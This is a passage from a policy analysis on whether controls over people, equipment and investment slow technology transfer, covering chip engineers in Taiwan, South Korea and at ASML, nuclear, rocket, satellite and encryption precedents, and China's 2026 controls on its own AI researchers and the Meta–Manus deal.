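Taiwanese engineers were only one source of China's progress. *Export Controls* (2002), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that China had cut its lag behind American chipmaking to two years or less, from seven to ten years in 1986. US officials had been trying to keep it three or four years behind. GAO credited European, Japanese and American chipmakers, which had set up joint ventures and factories in China and trained their Chinese staff. Companies in other countries also sold China equipment that the US government would not let American companies sell. In 1998 it stopped the American company Emcore from selling a Chinese institute a machine for making specialised chips, and the German company Aixtron sold the institute an equivalent one.

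Companies' caution also explains some of what the ban appears to have achieved. Industry executives told RAND that TSMC and its Taiwanese competitor UMC would not build their most advanced type of plant in China even if the law allowed it, because the companies feared for their intellectual property.

Taiwan's screening has stopped at least one large deal. In 2022 the electronics maker Foxconn invested in the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup through a Chinese subsidiary, without applying for approval. Taiwan fined Foxconn, which then withdrew. But Unigroup already had money from China's national chip fund, so the withdrawal probably affected Foxconn more than Chinese chipmaking.

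### Taiwan's controls on engineers

Taiwan once required all its people to get permission before travelling to China. From 2003 it eased the rule until only eight categories of people, such as soldiers and senior officials, still had to apply, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Chip engineers did not need permission. More than 3,000 had left for Chinese companies by 2019, according to CNAS's *Building a Silicon Bulwark* (2022). The South China Morning Post puts the number of Taiwanese engineers in China's chip industry in the tens of thousands, but that figure may include staff at Taiwanese companies' plants in China.

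The most important departure was probably that of Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC who moved to its South Korean competitor Samsung. In 2015, after he had already helped Samsung for years, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working there until the end of the year. This was the first time a Taiwanese court had imposed such a ban after an executive's non-compete agreement had expired, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015).

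Liang joined SMIC in 2017. Lien and Shen, in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, expected him to help it produce chips with FinFETs, transistors shaped like raised fins that waste less power. SMIC began making these chips in volume about two years later. In a leaked 2020 resignation letter, Liang wrote that his team had developed five generations of chip technology, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in about three years, and that a company would usually need more than ten. He had a motive to exaggerate, and SMIC also had state money and imported machines, but no other case in the industry suggests that one person had so large an effect.

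However, even experienced people need equipment. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Export Controls Are Quietly Frustrating China’s Ambitions* argued that Taiwanese executives were leaving SMIC because the company could not buy the most advanced tools.

Taiwan tightened its rules on people in June 2022. The year before, a Taiwanese chip designer called Hestia Power had suddenly dissolved, and its staff and technology had moved to a company in Shanghai, according to DIGITIMES. Under the new rules:

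- Anyone who steals a listed core technology and leaks it to China can go to prison for up to 12 years, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported.
- People who work on such technologies at organisations with enough government funding need permission to visit China, and still need it for up to three years after they leave that work, according to the Taipei Times (2022).
- Travelling without permission carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or about $65,000 to $325,000, according to another report in the Taipei Times (2023).

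The first list, in December 2023, had 22 technologies. By February 2026 it had 42, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026).

There is little evidence of how many engineers these rules have kept at home. Chinese companies were still recruiting in 2025, when Taiwanese investigators said that SMIC had hired engineers through a front company posing as a Samoan firm (*Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*, Fidelity). Having to hide its identity probably slows a company's recruiting, but TSMC's profits from the AI boom have also given its engineers a good reason to stay.

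The effect on open research is just as hard to measure. Taiwan's economy minister said the list would not affect regular technology exchanges, according to BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan Announces First Critical Technologies List*, but made that promise before anyone could check the result. The Swedish research institute ISDP (2025) names academic exchanges among the ways China has obtained Taiwanese technology, which gives officials a reason to look at universities. A scientist with a publicly funded chip project may now need a government committee's approval to attend a conference in Shanghai.

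### South Korea's prosecutions

South Korea has had a law on industrial technology since 2007. A company or university that developed a "national core technology" with public research money needs the government's approval to export it. If it used only its own money, it must notify the government, which can still stop the export. The law also affects investment, because a company that builds a factory abroad usually takes its technology there. In 2012 the government approved Samsung's plan for a large memory-chip plant in Xi'an. South Korea let its companies make memory chips in China while it prosecuted engineers who took the same kind of knowledge to Chinese competitors.

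The most important cases involve ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to CXMT. That December prosecutors charged ten more people. They said one former Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, and that the stolen knowledge had helped CXMT start mass-producing an advanced generation of DRAM in 2023.

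These prosecutions punished the people involved but came too late to stop CXMT. The company had also started with technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and had received generous support from the Chinese state.

Korean police had more success with Chengdu Gaozhen, a DRAM venture that a former Samsung and SK Hynix executive set up with the city of Chengdu. The police said that it made its first trial wafers about 15 months after construction began, and that developing such a process normally takes at least four or five years. On those figures, experienced Korean staff saved the venture about three years, although the police had an interest in making the leak look serious. The police also said that the plant stopped operating because of their investigation.

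South Korean courts have also punished academics. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a two-year sentence for a professor at KAIST, a leading science university, who had passed self-driving car technology to China while in a Chinese recruitment programme. The case does not show that the law restricts open research, because he had done more than publish a joint paper, but it could reasonably make other professors more careful about working with China.

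### The American rule on "US persons"

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The same rule limited how US persons, including green card holders, could help develop or produce certain advanced chips there, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Without this part of the rule, an American engineer could have kept helping a Chinese factory run Japanese machines that US export controls did not cover. US export controls on China had never applied to individuals before, and the change could have affected hundreds of executives and specialists, according to Fortune (2022).

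Chinese companies reacted within days. Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment, told its American employees to stop working on components and machinery. TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions* reported that the memory maker YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, although nobody outside the company knew how many there were. Fudzilla reported that YMTC's long-standing chief executive, who held a US passport, had stepped down shortly before the rule appeared. *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector*, by the market research firm IDTechEx, described "mass withdrawals" of American workers.

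Others found ways to stay. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but by 2025 the company's filings listed him as Chinese.

The departures did not cause any obvious collapse in output. In August 2023, ten months after the rule took effect, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Naura's revenue doubled between 2022 and 2024, from about 15 billion to 30 billion yuan. But Naura gained customers because the same rule stopped American equipment makers from supplying many Chinese factories, so its sales could have risen even if its engineers had become less productive.

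People with knowledge of China's chip programme gave Reuters a more favourable view of the controls, saying that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips (*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). They were referring to all the restrictions together. The limits on people and on machines began in the same week, so nobody can tell from output alone how much the limits on people added.

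The rule targeted factories and had little direct effect on university research. Companies interpreted it cautiously at first. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving all customers in China until it had worked out which ones the rule covered.

### ASML's former engineers

The Netherlands controlled ASML's machines much more strictly than it controlled the people who had built them. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block their sale to China, and no Chinese customer has bought one.

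Former ASML engineers faced little more than confidentiality agreements, which are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with state support. European privacy law also limits how closely ASML can track former employees.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Some had recently retired from ASML, and the laboratory gave recruits identity cards in false names. The team used parts from older ASML machines, some bought through intermediaries. Reuters' sources thought copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without people who knew it so well. The prototype had produced EUV light since early 2025 but had not made any working chips.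 Its main weakness was its optics, because the team could not get mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the machine had still produced no chips as of August 2026. In October, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines use at least 250 watts, so if exposure time depended only on power, the Chinese source would take about 17 times as long to print each wafer. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites a South Korean professor who said that China may publicise such prototypes partly to persuade other countries that export restrictions are pointless.

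Forecasts differ partly because they cover different achievements. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) based *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* on ASML's history.

| Source of the estimate | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government, according to Reuters' sources | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | The same | 2030 |
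| Langdao Silex, according to Jo | Commercial version of its light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Low and colleagues | EUV machines on a commercial scale | Late 2030s |
| Experts cited by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Probably after 2036 |

China has moved faster with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had started mass production of an advanced version. James puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

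The ban on EUV sales has caused the clearest delay in the industry. SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in 2018 for delivery the next year, so Chinese chipmakers have gone about seven years without equipment they would otherwise have had. Chip production has been delayed less, because SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines, though at greater expense.

RAND researchers concluded in 2004 that export controls on information technology would be impossible to enforce and would not slow China. That conclusion was reasonable when European and Japanese companies could replace American ones, but no other company could replace ASML.

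It is harder to say how much longer China would have needed without ASML's former staff. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If a Chinese team does it faster, that will be partly because of its recruits, but also because it knows the method works and has old machines to take apart.

The Dutch government is preparing to make "knowledge institutions" screen staff who could access sensitive technology. This could burden universities without preventing recruitment like that in Shenzhen, where the recruits had learned their skills at a company.

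### How AI know-how differs

In chipmaking, controls on people have mattered less than controls on the machines those people need. In 2001 SMIC had experienced people and could buy good machines, and it was making chips within months. The Shenzhen team was also experienced but could not buy an EUV machine, and it had made no chips more than a year after finishing its prototype.

One reason is that a factory needs practice as well as instructions. A chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a serious fault at any of them can ruin it. If each of 600 steps succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the share of good chips is

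0.999^600 ≈ 55%.

If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, the share rises to about 94 per cent. Engineers with a stolen list of steps would know what to do, but they could reach the higher figure only by running the line, finding faults and adjusting the equipment. An EUV machine is even harder to copy. It has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to Low and colleagues. No ASML engineer could take all the knowledge needed to build one to Shenzhen, because much of it belongs to other companies.

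AI engineers can test many ideas much faster than semiconductor engineers can. Suppose a new method needs 30 successive corrections, each requiring one test, and a recruit already knows 20 of them. If each test takes eight weeks, as it might when a wafer has to pass through a whole factory, the recruit saves 160 weeks, or about three years. If each test is a small training run that takes a day, the recruit saves 20 days. A lab with enough chips can therefore rediscover many small-scale techniques faster than it could hire someone who knows them.

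Experience can save more time on problems that appear only at full scale. If each correction takes a three-month training run to test, and the runs happen one after another, knowing 20 corrections in advance saves five years. The saving would usually be smaller, because a rival can stop a bad run early and reproduce some faults at smaller scale. Even so, the AI researchers most like ASML's veterans are those who have trained the largest models. Each may also know a larger share of what a rival needs than an ASML veteran does, because an AI lab keeps much of its know-how in-house, while ASML's is spread across thousands of suppliers.

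AI depends on advanced chips much as chipmaking depends on lithography machines, but the chips are harder to control. An EUV machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $250 million, so a government can track nearly every one. Smugglers can carry AI chips in ordinary luggage, and a Chinese company can rent chips in another country without moving them.

Taiwan's ban on chip plants also covered a more powerful kind of investor than most of those the US rules now affect. TSMC would have brought its own engineers and manufacturing methods to Shanghai, which few venture funds could do. If banning TSMC's plants did not keep a modern chipmaker from starting there, banning venture funds is unlikely to do more against AI developers that can raise money at home. The US proposal would also ban American company laboratories, which resemble TSMC's plants much more closely than venture funds do.

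## What controls on nuclear, space and cryptographic knowledge achieved

Governments have restricted people, machines and investment in the chip industry at the same time, so it is hard to say which restriction caused which delay. Four older cases each test a narrower claim. The spread of nuclear weapons tests whether the need for unwritten knowledge slows a country that already has the written kind. The career of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen tests whether restricting one person can backfire. American help after failed Chinese satellite launches tests whether business partners pass on know-how. The encryption rules of the 1990s test whether a government can control knowledge that fits in a file.

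### Copying the atomic bomb

The basic design of an atomic bomb has been public for decades. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a design is not enough, because weapons designers also rely on skills they have never managed to write down. If all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

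MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that the first plan for Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mainly because of practical problems such as how to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles. Weapons designers later told MacKenzie and a fellow sociologist that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on weapon design and had given up. Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress experience, but colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that experience was important.

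The United States later lost some of this knowledge itself. In the 2000s it struggled to remake a secret warhead material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had left.

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow at Los Alamos, but none of them had worked there. They had to repeat the American calculations and experiments, and tested their copy in 1949, four years after they received the documents.

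Britain had experienced people for its atomic bomb project, as more than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos. But the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the mission's written records stayed in America. The British team compiled a manual from memory and began work in 1947. It had to repeat experiments because it had left the results behind, and it never found a way to stop its explosive charges shrinking unevenly, so it filled the gaps with adhesive tape. It tested a bomb in October 1952, after five years, compared with about three for the Americans.

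These dates show that copying was slow, but not that experienced people made it faster. The Soviet team had documents and no veterans, yet it finished sooner than the British team, which had both veterans and a manual. Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while other British organisations were reluctant to release skilled staff to the British project. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. If plutonium was the last thing to arrive, the 1946 Act may have delayed the British bomb very little. By the time the United States resumed sharing in 1958, Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

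Unwritten knowledge also seems to matter less after the first success. The United States took seven years to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, although France took eight. China's AI developers already train models close to the frontier, so controls on people would probably delay them less than they would delay a country starting from nothing.

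Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. That probably holds for AI too, but the effect of a delay would differ. A bomb design from 1945 still works, so a country that is five years late ends up with much the same weapon. An AI lab that is a year late has last year's model and stays behind for as long as the leader keeps improving.

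### The Khan network

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from the European company Urenco. After using the designs in Pakistan, he and his suppliers marketed centrifuges, whole enrichment plants and a bomb design to Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The United States and Europe did not move to close the network until 2004, so export controls failed to contain the equipment.

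It is less clear how much the customers gained. The US State Department, quoted in The Dispatch (2021), said that Khan's help let countries "leapfrog the slow, incremental stages" of earlier programmes. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the help slowed them down. Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. No Urenco designer was there to explain the choice of materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler design in favour of Khan's and took about six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed a simple one themselves took two years on average. The network's standard parts also helped Western intelligence agencies track its shipments.

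Montgomery's argument is strongest for Pakistan, which had a simpler design to fall back on. Libya had too few trained people to do much with any centrifuge. Khan's help was of some use to Iran, though slowly, since Iran eventually enriched uranium in thousands of machines based on his design. Montgomery also notes that North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium and owed little to Khan.

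Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear bomb shows that equipment achieves little without skilled people. Western companies sold Iraq furnaces for casting uranium, presses for shaping explosives and high-speed cameras, and it collected the published literature thoroughly. MacKenzie reports that Iraq still had no bomb by 1991, after about 15 years, and that inspectors blamed a lack of skilled staff. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 had also delayed the programme.

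Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that controls on technology can work for much longer. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with very few people and little technical capacity. According to MIT News, today's controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. Kemp attributes this to countries' abilities growing while the technology stood still. Similarly, many organisations could now build an AI model like GPT-3, which only a few could have built in 2020. But the argument does not apply to frontier AI, because the leading developers keep raising the standard others have to reach.

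### Paying Soviet scientists to stay at home

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad. The US government assumed that a financially desperate weapons scientist was a proliferation risk, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. It could not forbid Russians to travel, so it paid the scientists to do civilian research at home. Its main international partner was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), established in Moscow in 1992.

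Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists to test whether Western grants made them less willing to work for such states. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. The share was 12 per cent among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among the rest, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of that size, but the grants may not have caused it, because scientists good enough to win one probably had better prospects at home. The survey also recorded only what scientists said they would consider, and it missed most of the people who knew how to build bombs because Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the interviewers out of its institutes.

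Even if the grants did halve the risk, that might not be enough. Among 1,000 weapons scientists, a fall from 25 to 12 per cent would still leave 120 willing to consider such a job. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Fuchs could cause damage, and Iran apparently found one. Dennis reports that it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach its engineers about fast-acting detonators.

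Much of the money went to people with no weapons knowledge. In 2007 GAO auditors examined 97 projects in a US Energy Department programme and found that more than half of their roughly 6,450 scientists claimed no experience with weapons. Some institutes said the money helped them recruit young scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. This benefited Russian science, but Congress had funded the programme for a different purpose.

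The best measurement of whether grants keep scientists at home comes from a private programme for basic researchers, most of whom had nothing to do with weapons. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any Soviet scientist who had published at least three papers since 1988. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists who narrowly qualified with otherwise very similar scientists who narrowly missed out because one of their three papers had appeared in 1987. The grant more than doubled a scientist's publications but had no significant effect on emigration overall. In Moscow it cut the emigration rate by 32 percentage points among those who stayed in science. A further $1,000 for the best scientists' research teams seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept those scientists productive enough for foreign universities to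 want them.

Ganguli's emigration results come from a draft, and the summary of the published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), does not mention them. They do show why paying people can either reduce or increase emigration, since the same money can make staying bearable or help pay for the move.

The Soviet programmes are a poor model for AI, because $500 was worth so much only in a ruined economy. An engineer at a leading American lab is already rich by most standards, and a Chinese company that wants to hire her can raise its offer. A grant could do more to keep doctoral students and academics, who are the focus of Yen's proposal for better public funding.

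Two other findings about scientists apply better to AI. An article in Physics Today observed that successful bomb programmes almost never recruited their experts from abroad, although many sent their first generation of scientists to foreign universities and brought them home. By 2000 the problem in the former Soviet Union had also shifted towards the training of foreign students. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe such students learning about weapons and missiles at institutes there, and report that Russia closed one such course for Iranians in 1998. Ganguli found that when a Russian scientist moved to the United States, citations to their Soviet-era papers rose compared with similar papers by scientists who had stayed. The papers were already in print, but people used them more once the author was nearby. Published AI methods may spread in the same way, so limiting researchers' movement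 could slow the use of open research as well as secret research.

### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen left China for the United States in 1935, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He worked on secret military projects during the Second World War and applied for US citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied, and the military withdrew his security clearance.

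Qian then decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. The government ordered his deportation but would not let him leave, apparently because it wanted his secret knowledge to go out of date first. For five years he taught at Caltech under surveillance and could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. He sailed for China in September 1955, after talks between the two governments that also covered American prisoners.

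The long wait probably made his knowledge of American weapons less useful. But he might never have taken that knowledge to China if he had kept his clearance. Official Chinese accounts say he always meant to return, though his application for U.S. citizenship suggests otherwise.

In 1956 Qian became the first head of the Chinese defence ministry's missile research institute, the Fifth Academy. Iris Chang's biography *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995) credits him with starting and overseeing work on several of China's early missiles and its first satellite. He seems to have contributed more as a planner and teacher than as a designer. He told China's leaders what was feasible, set priorities and trained engineers who had never worked on a rocket.

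Qian had a lot of help. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and advisers from 1957 until it withdrew its experts in 1960, and the first ballistic missile China built was a copy of the Soviet R-2. Other leading rocket engineers, including Ren Xinmin and Tu Shou'e, had also studied in the United States and had gone home voluntarily in the 1940s. China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian, though probably later, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much later.

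Qian's case shows that a restriction can backfire, but it is an extreme example. China had hardly anyone else with his experience, whereas its AI labs can now choose among thousands of trained researchers, so the departure of one professor would help it less today. However, suspicion in the 1950s fell on individuals, while some current proposals would affect every Chinese student or every partner of a listed university. Even a small chance of driving away each of several thousand people could lead to a greater total loss than the loss of Qian.

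### Satellite makers and Chinese rockets

In the 1990s American companies sent many of their satellites into orbit on cheap Chinese rockets. A rocket carrying a satellite built by Hughes exploded in January 1995, and another carrying a satellite built by Loral crashed near its launch site in February 1996. Insurers wanted explanations before covering more launches. Hughes's engineers discussed the rocket's nose cone with their Chinese counterparts. Loral led a committee that reviewed China's account of a guidance system fault, and Loral sent the committee's findings to China without an export licence.

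In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that this help had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could also improve ballistic missiles. Scholars at Stanford criticised much of the report later that year. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

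China's Long March rockets went almost 13 years without a launch failure after the autumn of 1996. American advice may have contributed to this record, but Chinese engineers also made their own repairs and reformed their quality control.

The episode is better evidence for investment screening than anything in the nuclear cases. Hughes and Loral gave advice about rockets because their own satellites depended on the launches, much as an investor helps a start-up because it owns part of the company. But both employed engineers who could judge a guidance system, so they were closer to corporate investors such as Qualcomm than to venture funds. Their advice also already fell under export control law, unlike much of what investors tell AI start-ups, so the government could punish both companies.

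Congress responded in 1998 by moving commercial satellites back to the State Department's list of weapons, effective March 1999. European manufacturers then began to offer satellites without controlled American parts, so that Chinese rockets could launch them.

American manufacturers blamed the rules for their falling market share, but the size and causes of the fall are disputed. By one widely quoted set of figures, the US share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent in 2008. By another, it fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. Demand for satellites also collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended around 2001, and European governments supported their own manufacturers. In a US government survey, companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls, but they had an interest in reporting a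 high figure. Congress allowed the president to relax the rules in 2013. Most commercial satellites came off the weapons list the next year, but the ban on sending them to China remained.

The controls deprived China of most of its Western launch customers but did not visibly slow its rocket development. China put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003 and was exporting communications satellites by 2007.

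### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf added the Wolf Amendment to the law that funds NASA, and Congress has renewed it ever since. It forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, or to host official Chinese visitors at its sites. NASA can make an exception if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity will not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials known to have taken part in human rights abuses. Projects that also include other countries can go ahead.

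NASA staff at first applied the rule too widely. In 2013 they barred Chinese nationals from a conference on planets around other stars at a NASA research centre in California, and several prominent astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf objected that his amendment covered only bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and its companies, and NASA reversed the decision.

The amendment has not visibly delayed China, which landed a probe on the far side of the Moon in 2019 and began assembling its own space station in 2021. NASA was not sharing rocket technology with China before 2011, so the amendment withheld little of military value. But American scientists lost easy access to Chinese missions. In 2023, when China offered foreign researchers samples of Moon rock from its Chang'e 5 mission, those with NASA funding could apply only after NASA had certified an exception.

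Like the Wolf Amendment, Moolenaar's 2026 bill would limit what federal money can pay for. It would probably hinder AI researchers less than the amendment hindered planetary scientists, because companies and private donors can fund AI papers, but only governments bring back Moon rock. It has the same weakness as a way of slowing a rival, because researchers can publish their results whoever funds them.

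### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market programs only if their keys had no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has

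2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days with about 120 workstations and some time on larger machines. A 128-bit key, which American customers could buy, has about 3 × 10^26 times as many.

The US government was trying to control encryption code that was already in libraries. It allowed exports of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several encryption programs, but in 1994 it refused to allow the export of a disk containing the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later printed its source code as a set of books, shipped them to Europe legally and scanned the pages into a computer.

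Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995. The State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish the code for Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and then that the licensing system was unconstitutional. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

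The government changed the rules before the court could. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003. Bernstein's lawsuit added to the pressure for change but set no binding precedent. However, another appeals court held in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code.

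Foreign competition also put pressure on the government. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A government or a careful criminal could easily obtain one. But most people use whatever comes with their software, and for several years the standard foreign version of Netscape's web browser used weak 40-bit keys. The controls therefore delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by a few years, but did not keep it from the foreign governments whose messages American spies most wanted to read.

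The export controls on cryptography also left a lasting weakness. Many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys long after anyone needed them, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

The encryption rules resemble controls on published AI methods and open-weight models, which anyone can easily copy. They are a poor guide to controls on unpublished training methods or secret model weights, because cryptographers had already published what the government was trying to restrict, while a leading AI lab still has secrets to protect. Controls on AI research would, however, raise the same constitutional problem as the encryption rules. Hawley's bill, which would stop an American professor from sending AI research to a colleague in China, would almost certainly face a challenge like Bernstein's. Courts have not settled whether model weights,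 which people do not write or read, also count as speech.

### The cases compared

The delays in the table are judgements, not measurements. Shortages of materials and skill held countries back more reliably than limits on information.

| Technology | Control | Delay achieved | Cost to research | Likeness to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bombs | US law of 1946 that ended sharing with Britain | Unknown, and small if plutonium was the bottleneck | High for an ally, which had to repeat experiments | Fair: both need unwritten skill and a scarce input, but AI changes faster |
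| Uranium centrifuges | Export controls on equipment | Uncertain; buyers' lack of skill probably mattered more | Low | Fair for older models, weak at the frontier |
| Soviet weapons expertise | Grants for civilian work at home | Unmeasured; recipients were about half as willing to consider work in the four countries | None; similar grants more than doubled publications | Weak for well-paid engineers, better for students and academics |
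| Rockets | Qian's loss of clearance and five-year detention | Up to five years, then a probable gain for China | The loss of a leading scientist | Fair, but China now has many more experts |
| Satellites | Weapons-list controls from 1999 | None visible in China's rockets | Mostly commercial; disputed loss of market share | Close for technology companies, weaker for venture funds |
| Space science | Wolf Amendment of 2011 | None visible | Fewer joint projects and harder access to Chinese samples | Close to bills that restrict federal research money |
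| Encryption | Limits on key length and on publishing code | A few years for ordinary users, little for capable governments | Licences to publish code, and years of litigation | Close for open-weight models, weak for secret methods |

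## China's controls on its own AI researchers, technology and capital

The controls described so far were mostly meant to keep knowledge from reaching China or another rival. In 2026 the Chinese government tightened its own controls to keep AI knowledge, and some of the people who have it, in the country. Few Western governments limit where private-sector AI researchers may travel, although some Americans have proposed restricting departing staff.

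Some of China's measures are published law. The public knows about others only from news reports, including Bloomberg's, that rely on unnamed sources. Officials could change or drop those measures without announcing it.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | How the public knows of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Order to undo Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus | Official decision |
| May | Travel approval for AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek | Bloomberg report |
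| 1 July | Outbound investment regulations take effect | Published law |
| 15 September | Exit and entry regulations take effect | Published law |
| September | Travel approval for some families | Bloomberg report |
| 16 October | Proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft |
| 1 December | More detailed outbound investment rules take effect | Published law |
| No official date | AI start-ups told to refuse American capital | News reports |

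### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company built Manus on other companies' language models, so its expertise lay more in getting models to finish long tasks than in training them.

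The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in spring 2025, and the US Treasury Department then made inquiries about the deal. Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around American limits on investing in Chinese AI. It seems to have worked, since the Treasury struggled to justify its review afterwards.

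Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion, roughly four times its earlier valuation. Chinese officials reportedly barred Manus's founders from leaving China while the purchase was under review. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the deal.

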